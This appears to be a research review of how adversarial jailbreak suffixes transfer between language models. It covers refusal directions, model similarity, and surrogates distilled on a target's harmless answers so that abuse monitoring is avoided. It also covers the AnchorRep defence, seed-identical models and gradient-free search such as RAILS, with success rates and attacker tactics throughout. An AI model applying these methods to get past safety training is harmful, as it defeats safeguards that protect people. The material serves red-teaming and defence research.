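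### Suffixes between Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between models on a much smaller scale, with 9,900 observations in each direction. Suffixes from the more aligned Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2.

For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression resembled the one for Qwen's own suffixes. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by 3.8, and the three measurements explained 35 percent of the variation. Too few suffixes succeeded when transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to find any significant effect.

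The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that Qwen is an easier target. When each model was attacked with its own suffixes, the attack also worked on many more requests for Qwen than for Llama 3.2. A well-defended source may also force GCG to find stronger suffixes, but testing this requires more than two models, because several sources must be compared on the same target.

In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes from Llama 2, the hardest target, worked better on Mistral than suffixes from three other models, but on Vicuna they did no better than those from DeepSeek. A resistant source model may help somewhat, but the target's own resistance seems to matter far more.

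The regressions within each model show what a suffix has to do on a model to succeed there, but they only partly explain transfer between models. Explaining transfer also requires knowing how well a suffix's push on the source model predicts its push on the target, which Ball and colleagues do not report.

The study also tests only four models, all with 13 billion parameters or fewer, compared with 40,000 suffixes. A measurement that separates good suffixes from bad ones on Qwen may not explain why a suffix works on Qwen and fails on Llama. Comparing whole representations across many models, or across models that differ only in their training seed, addresses that question more directly.

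*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports suffixes that transferred poorly, even within a model family. One suffix was built to steer Gemma 2 2B away from refusing. It jailbroke that model on 7 of 22 new requests, but failed on the 9B version for all 22 requests used to build it. A suffix built for Qwen3 1.7B worked on that model for 13 of 22 new requests. On the 22 requests used to build it, it worked 10 times on Qwen3 1.7B, 7 times on the similarly sized Qwen2.5 1.5B and twice on Qwen3 4B.

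### Whether one direction is enough

The refusal direction is at least easy to estimate consistently. *AnchorRep* (2026) recomputed it on Llama 3 8B with different templates, random seeds and numbers of requests. The cosine similarity to the original direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed at 0.94 or above unless two of these factors changed together.

But different kinds of refusal give different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 types, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests a model can't carry out. The directions for two types typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making models refuse more of everything. But on Gemma 2 9B, erasing the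 direction for any single type reversed at most 14 percent of refusals, while erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types reversed 81 percent.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusal using gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They found regions of these directions spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They also found some that are largely unaffected when v is erased. GCG could influence one of these through the input. Suffixes trained both to suppress it and to produce an agreeable opening jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time.

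This makes the orthogonal shift harder to interpret. A suffix can move activations orthogonally to v and still act on refusal through a direction that v misses. Other orthogonal movement might only garble the answer. The shift combines both kinds of movement, which could be why its sign differs between models.

The direction v may also mix harmfulness with refusal, because harmful and harmless requests differ in content as well as in how the model responds. Arditi and colleagues accept that v might represent harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026) describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful.

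Suppressing refusal does not guarantee a harmful answer. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) replaced GCG's usual loss with losses that directly reduce activity along v, and ran short searches on Llama 2 7B. Most of the answers no longer contained refusal phrases, but automated judges rated few of them harmful. Erasing v inside the model produced harmful answers more than half the time. The suffixes evidently removed the usual refusal wording without having the full effect of erasing v.

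Even the effect of fully erasing v depends on the rest of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues permanently removed v from Llama 2 7B by editing its weights, and the edited model complied with 79.9 percent of harmful requests. When they restored the model's default system message, which contains safety instructions, compliance fell to 22.6 percent.

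## Twenty models compared, and surrogates trained to resemble the target

A suffix might work on Qwen and fail on Llama because the two models represent text differently in general, not only along the refusal direction. Testing this idea requires many models and a way to measure how similar any two are. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The work later appeared at the ICLR conference under a bolder title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

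They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Most of the strategies, such as asking the model to play a character or putting the request in a cipher, don't use gradients, but two append GCG suffixes from earlier work. They didn't optimize any inputs on a source model in this part of the study, so "transfer" only means that an input that works on one model also works on another.

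### Strength, success and similarity

Each model answered each input ten times, for a total of about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini scored them from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one. The strength of a jailbreak is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest score. If one answer scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

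The distinction matters because the scores varied a lot between attempts. For nearly one prompt in five, the best answer got the highest possible score and the worst got the lowest. A study that samples only one answer per prompt will therefore record many failures where a second try would have worked.

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models as follows:

1. Give both models the same harmless prompts.
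2. Record each model's activations at the end of the prompt, in a layer 80 percent of the way through the network.
3. For each prompt, list the k other prompts whose activations are closest to it.
4. Count the links between neighbours that both models share, and divide by the number of links that appear in either.

They used 10,000 prompts and k = 100. Here is an example with five prompts and k = 1:

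| Prompt | Closest prompt in model 1 | Closest prompt in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Pancake recipe | Pancake recipe |
| Birthday poem | Thank-you letter | Thank-you letter |
| Thank-you letter | Letter of complaint | Birthday poem |
| Letter of complaint | Thank-you letter | Birthday poem |

The models agree on the first three rows, so they share three of the seven distinct links. Their similarity is therefore 3/7, or about 0.43. This is lower than the share of neighbours in common (three in five) because each disagreement adds two links to the total.

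This measure works for models with different tokenizers and different numbers of activations, since it only compares prompts within each model. Rotating a model's internal coordinates doesn't change the score, but stretching them can. Two networks with the same outputs but different internals could therefore get a low score, even though every text attack would transfer between them.

The measure can also miss differences that matter. When Angell (2026) presented the work in a talk, a listener pointed out that a Llama model would have almost the same representations before and after refusal training but refuse very different things. Angell accepted that someone could construct a counterexample. He and his colleagues had deliberately chosen harmless prompts to keep the measure independent of refusal, so that any link with jailbreaks would be more surprising. All 20 of their models had gone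 through safety training, so the sample contains no pair like the listener's.

### What the AUROC measures

For each source and target, Angell and colleagues measured how well an input's strength on the source predicts whether it succeeds on the target, counting a best score of at least 0.5 as a success. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that fails on the target. An AUROC of 1 means that every input that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than every input that fails, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

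Suppose four inputs have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the source, and only those at 0.9 and 0.3 fool the target. There are four ways to pair a success with a failure. The success is stronger in all but one (0.3 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

The AUROC measures how well an input's strength on the source predicts whether it succeeds on the target, not how often inputs succeed. If only the 5 strongest of 10,000 inputs succeed on the target, the AUROC is 1 and the success rate is 0.05 percent. If 9,000 succeed, with no relation to their strength on the source, the AUROC is about 0.5 and the success rate is 90 percent.

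Twenty models give 380 pairs of source and target. Similarity is the same in both directions, so Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions, which leaves 190 values. Averaging hides any difference in transfer between the two directions, such as the one Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, but dissimilar pairs had both low and high ones. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama 70B. Angell said in his talk that, across the full set of models, similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

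Some of the high values may come from pooling 33 strategies. According to the ICLR abstract, persona prompts transfer far more often than ciphers. If role-play works on two models and neither can decode a cipher, a prompt's strength on one model will predict its success on the other fairly well, even if strength can't predict which of two role-play prompts will work.

Model families complicate the comparison because models in the same family tend to be more similar and also often share training data and methods. *AnchorRep* separates pairs within a family from pairs across families, using attacks that GCG had optimized on the source model. Within families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer success was 0.91. Across families it was −0.34, so attacks tended to transfer somewhat less between more similar models. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

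These results don't directly contradict those of Angell and colleagues, because the attacks and the measures of similarity and transfer all differ. But they limit how useful similarity is for choosing a source model. Someone attacking a closed commercial model often has no open model from the same family and must choose one from another family, where the correlation between similarity and transfer had the wrong sign.

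### Training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made the attacker's source models more similar to their targets. They used distillation, training each source model (the student) to imitate the answers of its target (the teacher).

They collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and fine-tuned the source on them. They mixed in 5,120 of the source's own refusals of harmful requests, because a model fine-tuned only on harmless answers tends to stop refusing. The target never received a harmful request during this process, so a company monitoring its chatbot for abuse would have little to notice. Because the source learns from ordinary text, the two models can use different tokenizers.

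| Target (teacher) | Source (student) | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14, from 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

For the largest pair, the gain means the models shared an average of about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, up from 44. Similarity above 0.5 was rare among the original 20 models, so these changes are substantial. Most of the increase came early in training. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one had almost no effect on their similarity, perhaps because the two had already learned from the same data.

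Angell and colleagues then took the inputs whose strength on the source exceeded a threshold and averaged their success scores on the target. This average rose for all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

Distillation changed which inputs counted as strong on the source, but it made no input more effective against the target, because the target and the 10,329 inputs stayed the same. For example, one well-known persona prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but little effect on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this prompt too. The prompt's failures on Llama then dropped out of the average, which raised it. A distilled source is therefore better for choosing among existing attacks, which helps an attacker avoid wasted attempts.

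Angell and colleagues also used GCG to build new suffixes on each source, before and after distillation. They first erased the refusal direction inside the source so that it would answer a harmful request. They then used GCG to optimize suffixes that would elicit that answer, instead of a short agreeable opening. Suffixes from the distilled sources transferred better at every threshold. In his talk, Angell called the improvement marginal for the smallest pair and said the relative increase was almost 50 percent or more for the larger ones.

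Here the attacks are new, so distillation may have led the search to better suffixes. The transfer rate still counts only suffixes that are strong on the source. If a distilled source is harder to break, an attacker could get a higher transfer rate but fewer working attacks.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about internal representations than the second title suggests. Distillation trains the source to answer as the target does, so the two models' outputs become more alike as well as their internals, and either change could improve transfer. The timing doesn't show which one did, because similarity jumped early and then levelled off, and transfer didn't follow that pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They tested three pairs with one training recipe and one white-box attack. Fine-tuning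 the same sources on a third model's answers would help to show how much of the gain comes from resembling the target and how much from fine-tuning itself.

A distilled surrogate can also have weaknesses that its target lacks. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama 3 8B model trained to imitate Meditron-7B, a medical model. The surrogate gave unsafe answers to 65 percent of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 49 percent for Meditron and 48 percent for Llama 3 before the training. A random search then found a jailbreak for the surrogate in all 100 cases tried. An attacker who judged Meditron by this surrogate would overestimate how vulnerable Meditron is.

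Attackers are better placed when the target is a fine-tuned version of an open model, because they can inspect the original. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict from the original model whether a jailbreak would transfer to its fine-tuned descendants. For descendants of the Llama 2 7B chat model, including one not seen in training, probes reading the deeper layers were right about 75 percent of the time or more. That accuracy helps an attacker choose which jailbreaks to try, but many will still fail.

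### Pushing representations apart

If similarity causes transfer, a developer should be able to block transferred attacks by making a model less similar to the models that attackers can download. *AnchorRep*, a defence built on this idea, adds a small set of trained weights to the model. The training pushes the model's activations on harmful prompts away from those of a fixed anchor model.

The defence measures similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA tabulates how similar each model's activations are for every pair of prompts, then compares the two models' tables. A value of 1 means the patterns are the same, and a value near 0 that they are unrelated. Other terms in the training loss move harmful prompts towards a refusal direction and keep the model's behaviour steady on harmless ones. The training uses 30 harmful prompts and no attack strings.

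The researchers tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters against 100 GCG prompts from each of 20 source models. On models defended with AnchorRep, transferred attacks succeeded at most 1.1 percent of the time, and never on Vicuna or Phi-3. The success rate fell most on Mistral, from 36 percent to about 1 percent. Other defences worked about as well but had worse side effects. Circuit Breakers stopped every transferred attack on Llama 3, but 77 percent of the model's answers to harmless requests were gibberish. AnchorRep produced no gibberish on any of the five models.

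An experiment on Mistral casts doubt on the explanation, though. The researchers varied how strongly the training pushed the representations apart and left the rest of the loss alone:

| Push away from the anchor | Success of transferred attacks | Change in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| Weak | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| Chosen setting | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
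| Strong | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Transfer disappeared even without the push, because the remaining terms taught the model to refuse far more. The researchers also report that the push alone nearly eliminates successful attacks but damages ordinary answers. In the full defence, the push mainly stops refusals from spreading to harmless requests. AnchorRep is therefore a useful combination, but its low transfer rates don't show that similar representations had caused the transfer.

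The researchers also attacked the defended models with full access to their weights. They ran five attacks on each of the five models. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 cases and raised it in none. GCG's success rate fell by 12 to 36 percentage points on four models and didn't change on Llama 3.

Two attacks still succeeded fairly often. An attack that adjusts embeddings freely, as soft prompts do, succeeded 40 to 88 percent of the time on the two 14B models. An attack in which another language model repeatedly rewords the request succeeded 42 percent of the time on Llama 3, compared with 50 percent without the defence. All five attacks were standard ones, and an attacker who designed a loss around this defence might do better.

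### A surrogate that comes with a guarantee

Distillation on harmless answers can't supply the assumption behind the 2e bound, which requires the source and target losses to stay close on every input. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, get a guarantee by other means. Their method attacks image classifiers, and it keeps testing its candidates on the target:

1. Query the target on a few hundred images, including the one to be altered, and train a small surrogate to reproduce the target's labels.
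2. Use the surrogate's gradients to find an altered image that the surrogate mislabels, within a set distance of the original.
3. Try that image on the target, and stop if the target gives it the same wrong label.
4. Otherwise, add the image to the training data with the target's label and retrain the surrogate.
5. Search again, in a smaller region around the image that just failed.

The proof requires four assumptions. First, the surrogate gives every image in its training data the same label as the target does, and scores that label more than 2ε above any other. Second, the surrogate's scores change by at most γ per unit of distance. Third, the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. Fourth, the distance between each new image and the one before it is at most t times the previous such distance, where t is below 1.

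If the first search has radius δ, the image in round j is at most t^(j−1)δ from the one before it. No score can differ between the two images by more than

γ t^(j−1) δ.

This quantity shrinks every round and eventually drops below ε. From then on, the leading score falls by less than ε and any rival rises by less than ε, so a label that led by 2ε still leads, and the surrogate gives both images the same label. That label is wrong, because the attack on the surrogate succeeded. But the earlier image is in the training data, where the surrogate agrees with the target, so the target must already have mislabelled it.

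The attacker here learns how the target handles each candidate, so this is consistent with the argument that a source model alone can't guarantee transfer. The surrogate only has to match the target on the images tried so far. The next image differs only slightly from those, and the limit on how fast the surrogate's scores change extends the match to it.

The proof depends on the assumption that the attack on the surrogate always succeeds. If the target labels every image in the region correctly, the proof implies that the attack on the surrogate must eventually fail. Chistyakova and Pautov note that an attacker can check the assumption in practice, but the check happens during the attack, so it can't guarantee success beforehand.

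The guaranteed number of rounds can also be large. The experiments used δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99. If ε were 0.1 and γ were 10, the quantity above would take about 250 rounds to fall below ε. In most of the experiments, the attacker had 500 queries and spent 300 of them on the first training set. The remaining 200 queries would allow at most 200 rounds, which would shrink the region only to about 13 percent of its original radius. The proof may therefore not cover the attacks that succeeded within the budget.

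The attacks succeeded on all 100 test images in every setting. The method used an average of about 490 of its 500 queries, or 291 of 300 in the tests with the smaller budget. A first success takes fewer queries than these averages, because the method keeps looking for a smaller change after it finds one that works. HopSkipJump, an older attack that queries the target without a surrogate or a guarantee, also succeeded on at least 99 percent of the images in every setting, but it altered them more. In three of the four tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the new method's average change was bigger than the stated radius of 0.125, so some of its successes seem to lie outside the region that the proof describes.

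The assumption about shrinking distances fails for text, because two different 20-token suffixes differ by at least one token swap. Once the permitted distance falls below one swap, the only string left is the one that just failed. The retrained surrogate agrees with the target about that string, so the attack on the surrogate fails too. The proof could reach its conclusion before that point only if every single swap changed the surrogate's scores by less than ε, but GCG makes progress because single swaps often change the loss considerably. Measuring distance between embeddings doesn't help, since the embeddings of real tokens are also far apart.

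An attacker could still get a kind of guarantee without a surrogate by trying every string in a region. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 2 million neighbours that differ by one token.

Chatbots raise two more difficulties. The proof treats the target's label as fixed, but a chatbot may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, as Angell and colleagues found when they collected ten answers per prompt. The surrogate would also need the target's responses to hundreds of harmful prompts, and sending those is conspicuous, which distilling on harmless answers avoids. A text classifier fits the assumptions better, because it returns the same label each time and its owner has less reason to object to the queries, but the distance between one word and the next is just as large for a classifier.

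## 150 models trained alike that fail on different prompts

Comparisons between model families, like those in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, mix differences in data, design, tokenizer and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) held nearly all of these factors fixed and asked whether a second model, trained on the same data in the same way, would fail on the same jailbreaks as the first.

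### The design

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. A number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the text. Post-training comes next and teaches the model to hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests.

Chang and colleagues took their pretrained models from *DataDecide* (2025), a public suite for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 text collections, called data recipes. For each recipe, they used three models with 1 billion parameters, which had each trained on 100 billion tokens and differed only in their seed. They post-trained all 75 models the same way, first fine-tuning them on example answers, including refusals, and then applying DPO. They did this twice for each model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced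 150 models with the same architecture and tokenizer.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million answers. Of these prompts, 2,000 came from the public benchmark WildJailbreak and 1,212 from another, HarmBench, where each prompt places a harmful request in one of 91 jailbreak templates. A judge model called WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or non-refusal. Chang and colleagues then calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt, and the correlation between these rates for every pair of models.

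Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would correlate at less than 1. Chang and colleagues therefore divided each correlation by the one expected between two sets of answers from the same model. In one group of pairs, dividing the raw correlation of 0.930 by about 0.944 gave 0.985.

### Which prompts succeed

Chang and colleagues call two models twins if they share a pretraining run and differ only in the order of their post-training examples. Models that share a data recipe but come from different pretraining runs are called siblings here.

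| Pair | What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Twins | Pretraining run and data | 0.984 |
| Siblings | Data only | 0.811 |
| Unrelated models | Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

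The effect of the data may be small partly because the 25 recipes overlap. They come from five groups of source datasets, and many are filtered versions or mixtures of one another. One of the more unusual recipes keeps only the 3 percent of documents that a classifier rates highest. Its models correlated at 0.794 with each other but only 0.647 with models from other recipes, so for this recipe the data mattered nearly as much as the training run.

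A model's pattern of failures can usually identify its pretraining run. Given a model's non-refusal rates on 50 random prompts, Chang and colleagues picked out its twin among all 75 runs 98 percent of the time. Even with all the prompts, they identified the data recipe of a model from a new run only 24 times out of 50.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

The seed alone does not determine which jailbreaks work on a model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, with the same starting weights and the same order of text. After post-training, the models from the three runs correlated with one another at 0.844 on average, which is much closer to the 0.814 for siblings from the same recipe than to the 0.985 for twins.

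Graphics processors don't always add up numbers in the same order, which can change the rounding. In a short test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million after one step. Training magnified such differences. By the end of the first full rerun, its weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the text, had no detectable effect on the correlation.

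Even an attacker who knew a target's data, code and seed, and could repeat its training, would therefore not get a close copy to use as a source model. At least at this scale, the attacker needs the target's actual pretrained weights.

### Smaller models and human labels

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison for one data recipe at smaller sizes. The correlation between siblings was 0.784 at 150 million parameters and 0.770 at 300 million, compared with 0.814 for the same recipe at 1 billion. Twins stayed above 0.98 at every size. The gap between twins and siblings was smallest in the largest models, but with a second judge it was smallest at 150 million parameters, so the results show no clear trend to extrapolate to larger models.

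The judge, WildGuard, is a bigger concern because it often misclassifies refusals as compliance. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8 percent, and a correction based on human labels reduced this to 27.8 percent. Such errors could make twins look more alike than they are, because twins tend to write nearly identical answers and the judge may misclassify both.

To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. With their labels, twins correlated at 0.635 and siblings at 0.479, a difference of 0.156. WildGuard's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers. All these correlations are low because they use only three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The 95 percent interval for the difference with the researchers' labels runs from 0.036 to 0.294, which supports a gap but leaves its size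 uncertain.

### How much still carries over

A correlation of 0.811 is high. Its square is about 0.66, so one model's rates account for roughly two thirds of the variation in its sibling's.

The most effective prompts carry over even better than that suggests. For each model, Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of prompts that worked most often and tried them on other models. The prompts were only about 7 percent less effective on a sibling and 8 percent less effective on a model trained on different data. To keep chance from inflating the prompts' score on the first model, they chose the prompts using half of its answers and scored them on the other half.

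Complete reversals were also rare. About 2 prompts in 1,000 succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on one model and at most 10 percent on a sibling. But smaller declines were common. Of the prompts that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time on one model, 75 percent also did so on its twin and 61 percent on a sibling.

The ranking of attacks was much less stable. The best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best on its twin in 67 percent of pairs, but on a sibling in only 27 percent. These results are compatible, as a made-up example with three templates shows:

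| Template | Success on model A | Success on model B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% |
| Y | 88% | 84% |
| Z | 85% | 83% |

The average success rate falls by only 6 percent from A to B, but X, the best template on A, is the worst on B. Even so, X's success rate on B is only 4 points below that of the best template. A researcher who tested only A and called X the strongest attack would be wrong about B.

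Near-ties like these explain only part of the instability. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a sibling 25 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent on a twin. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed on siblings 9 percent of the time. So a study that ranks attacks on one model could rank them differently on another model trained the same way.

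A correlation also doesn't measure how often a model fails overall. If three prompts succeed 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time on one model and 45, 25 and 5 percent on another, the correlation is 1, although the second model is half as vulnerable. The data recipe seems to matter more for the overall rate. It accounted for 49 percent of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the order of post-training examples for 19 percent. These shares are uncertain, and with the second judge the pretraining run had a larger share than the data recipe.

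Siblings agree in large part because some templates work well on nearly every model and some requests are easy for nearly every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues estimated these template and request effects for each model on the HarmBench prompts and subtracted them. This left the part of each success rate that depends on the particular combination of template and request. On this part, twins still correlated at 0.946, but siblings at only 0.421.

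### Refusal inside sibling models

Chang and colleagues also compared the refusal directions of twelve models trained on one data recipe. Twins' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while siblings' were almost perpendicular, at −0.021. Erasing a sibling's direction from a model hardly affected that model's refusals.

The result changed when the researchers first rotated the sibling's direction to fit the other model's coordinates, using both models' activations on the same instructions. On average, erasing the rotated direction increased compliance with plain harmful requests 90 percent as much as erasing the model's own direction did. Siblings therefore seem to have similar refusal mechanisms in different internal coordinates. Since different coordinates alone can't stop a text attack, something else must explain why siblings fail on different prompts.

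Part of the explanation is evidently that the same jailbreak triggers refusal more strongly in some runs than in others. In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues adjusted how strongly a model's activations aligned with its own refusal direction on each prompt, to match the relative strength of that alignment in a sibling. Changing this one number per prompt moved the correlation between the two models about halfway from the sibling level to the twin level. When they assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, the models agreed less than before.

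### When the safety data changes

The comparisons so far use the same safety data for every model. Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples, about 13 percent of the fine-tuning data, with examples from other public datasets. Two models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, far below the 0.811 for siblings that share safety data. The researchers had expected the two models to remain more alike than siblings.

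Almost all of the drop came from the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390. The original safety data included other WildJailbreak prompts, which probably made the models trained on it respond to this kind of attack in a particular way. On the HarmBench prompts, the correlation was 0.821, slightly above the 0.773 for siblings with the same safety data. Changing the order of the post-training examples therefore matters little, but changing the examples can matter more than a new pretraining run.

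Models that score alike can also respond differently to the same further training, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of one partly pretrained model and gave each different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusal and capability, but identical further training then led to very different results.

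### What a test with suffixes would need

All 150 models are far smaller than commercial chatbots. Repeating the study with larger models would take a lot of computing power, since it needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite earlier runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

The prompts also came from public benchmarks, and Chang and colleagues did not optimize any of them on a source model. A GCG suffix might transfer less well between siblings if the search overfits to one run, and the low correlation for particular combinations of template and request makes this plausible. But a suffix that exploits a pattern every run learns from the data would transfer well.

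Existing tests of suffixes don't answer the question. The two Llama 2 models that Meade and colleagues tested differ in size as well as pretraining run. Several of the Qwen models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also differ in both, and suffixes from one model succeeded on others in the family roughly a quarter to a third of the time. *One Leak Away* optimizes attacks on a pretrained model so that they still work after fine-tuning, but the pretrained model and its fine-tuned targets share a pretraining run.

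Chang and colleagues have released their post-trained models, so researchers could test suffixes on them directly:

1. Run GCG on models from many pretraining runs, using the same requests and the same number of steps.
2. Repeat each search from many random starts, as in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*.
3. Try every suffix on its source, the source's twin, its siblings and models trained on other data, with several answers each time.
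4. Send the same requests with no suffix and with random tokens of the same length.
5. Compare the changes in attack success rate, and check a sample of the judge's labels by hand.

If suffixes worked on twins but failed on siblings, differences between pretraining runs would be enough to stop transfer. If they worked on both, the failures between commercial models would more likely come from differences in data, design, tokenizer or safety training. If they failed even on twins, reordering the post-training examples would be enough to break a suffix.

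The same experiment could test whether the search favours strings on which the models disagree. Researchers would measure the token-forcing loss on the source and on a sibling, for both the optimized suffixes and the random tokens. If there is a winner's curse, the sibling's loss should exceed the source's by more on the optimized suffixes than on the random tokens. Since all the models share a tokenizer, GCG could also optimize one suffix on several siblings at once. Testing that suffix on a sibling left out of the search would show whether it depends less on any one training run.

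## Search without gradients, compared at equal cost

Most of the optimized suffixes in the transfer tests so far came from GCG, so their failures could reflect a weakness in the search as well as differences between models. Running the same search without the gradient shows how much the gradient contributes. The comparison is fair only if both searches do the same amount of computation, because a search that tries more strings usually finds a better one.

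### What the gradient costs

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Unlike running time, the number of operations doesn't vary greatly with the processor and software. Counting operations also puts gradient steps, queries to the target and calls to a helper model on one scale.

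The gradient accounts for a small part of GCG's compute. At each step, GCG needs one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, then a forward pass for every swap in its batch (*Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, 2024). A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. With a batch of 512 swaps, the gradient therefore takes about as much compute as 3 forward passes, or 0.6 percent of the step's total. An attacker saves very little by dropping the gradient, so its value depends on whether it leads GCG to test better swaps.

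### RAILS

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, introduced a grey-box search called RAILS (random iterative local search). It reads a model's output probabilities and works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the current suffix, each with a random token swap.
2. Compute the loss of every copy and save it in a history.
3. Continue from the copy with the lowest loss and repeat.
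4. At the end, choose 100 suffixes from the history. Half have the lowest losses, and half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen steps.
5. Generate the source model's answers to these 100 and keep the suffixes whose answers a classifier rates as harmful and relevant.
6. Try up to 20 of the remaining suffixes on the target.

RAILS also changes the loss. The ordinary token-forcing loss can fall because later tokens of the chosen opening become more likely, even if the model would never produce the first one. RAILS adds a large fixed penalty for every token after the point where the model's most likely output departs from the opening, so the search has to get the first token right before improving the second helps much.

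Nurlanov and colleagues compared several versions with GCG on Llama 2 7B. Every attack used 20-token suffixes and 250,000 loss evaluations.

| Attack | Success |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |
| RAILS with the ordinary loss, no selection from the history and one attempt | 42% ± 4 |
| Full RAILS | 80% ± 2 |
| Full RAILS, but with one attempt | 78% ± 3 |
| Full RAILS, but with the ordinary loss | 77% ± 1 |

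The stripped-down search did about as well as GCG, so the gradient gave no measurable advantage at this budget. Returning to one attempt or to the ordinary loss lowered the full version's result by only 2 or 3 points. Selection from the history therefore probably explains most of the rise from 42 to 80 percent, although none of these tests removes selection alone.

GCG could use the same kind of selection. It also computes the loss of many suffixes at every step, and an attacker could save those suffixes and screen the answers afterwards. Screening takes little compute by comparison. If the 100 answers have at most 512 tokens each, they total at most 51,200 tokens, while 250,000 evaluations of a 20-token suffix process at least 5 million. The difference between 80 and 45 percent is therefore mostly due to selection, which GCG didn't have in this test.

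The choice of suffixes to screen also matters. When Nurlanov and colleagues screened the best suffixes from the 100 steps with the lowest losses, about 78 percent of requests had at least one suffix that worked on the source model. Mixing in suffixes from random steps raised this to 86 percent. Suffixes with the lowest losses are often near-copies of each other, so when one fails, the others tend to fail too.

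### An agreeable opening and a full answer

Selection helps because the loss measures only how likely the model is to begin with the chosen opening. The probability of a full answer is

P(opening) × P(full answer | opening) + P(no opening) × P(full answer | no opening).

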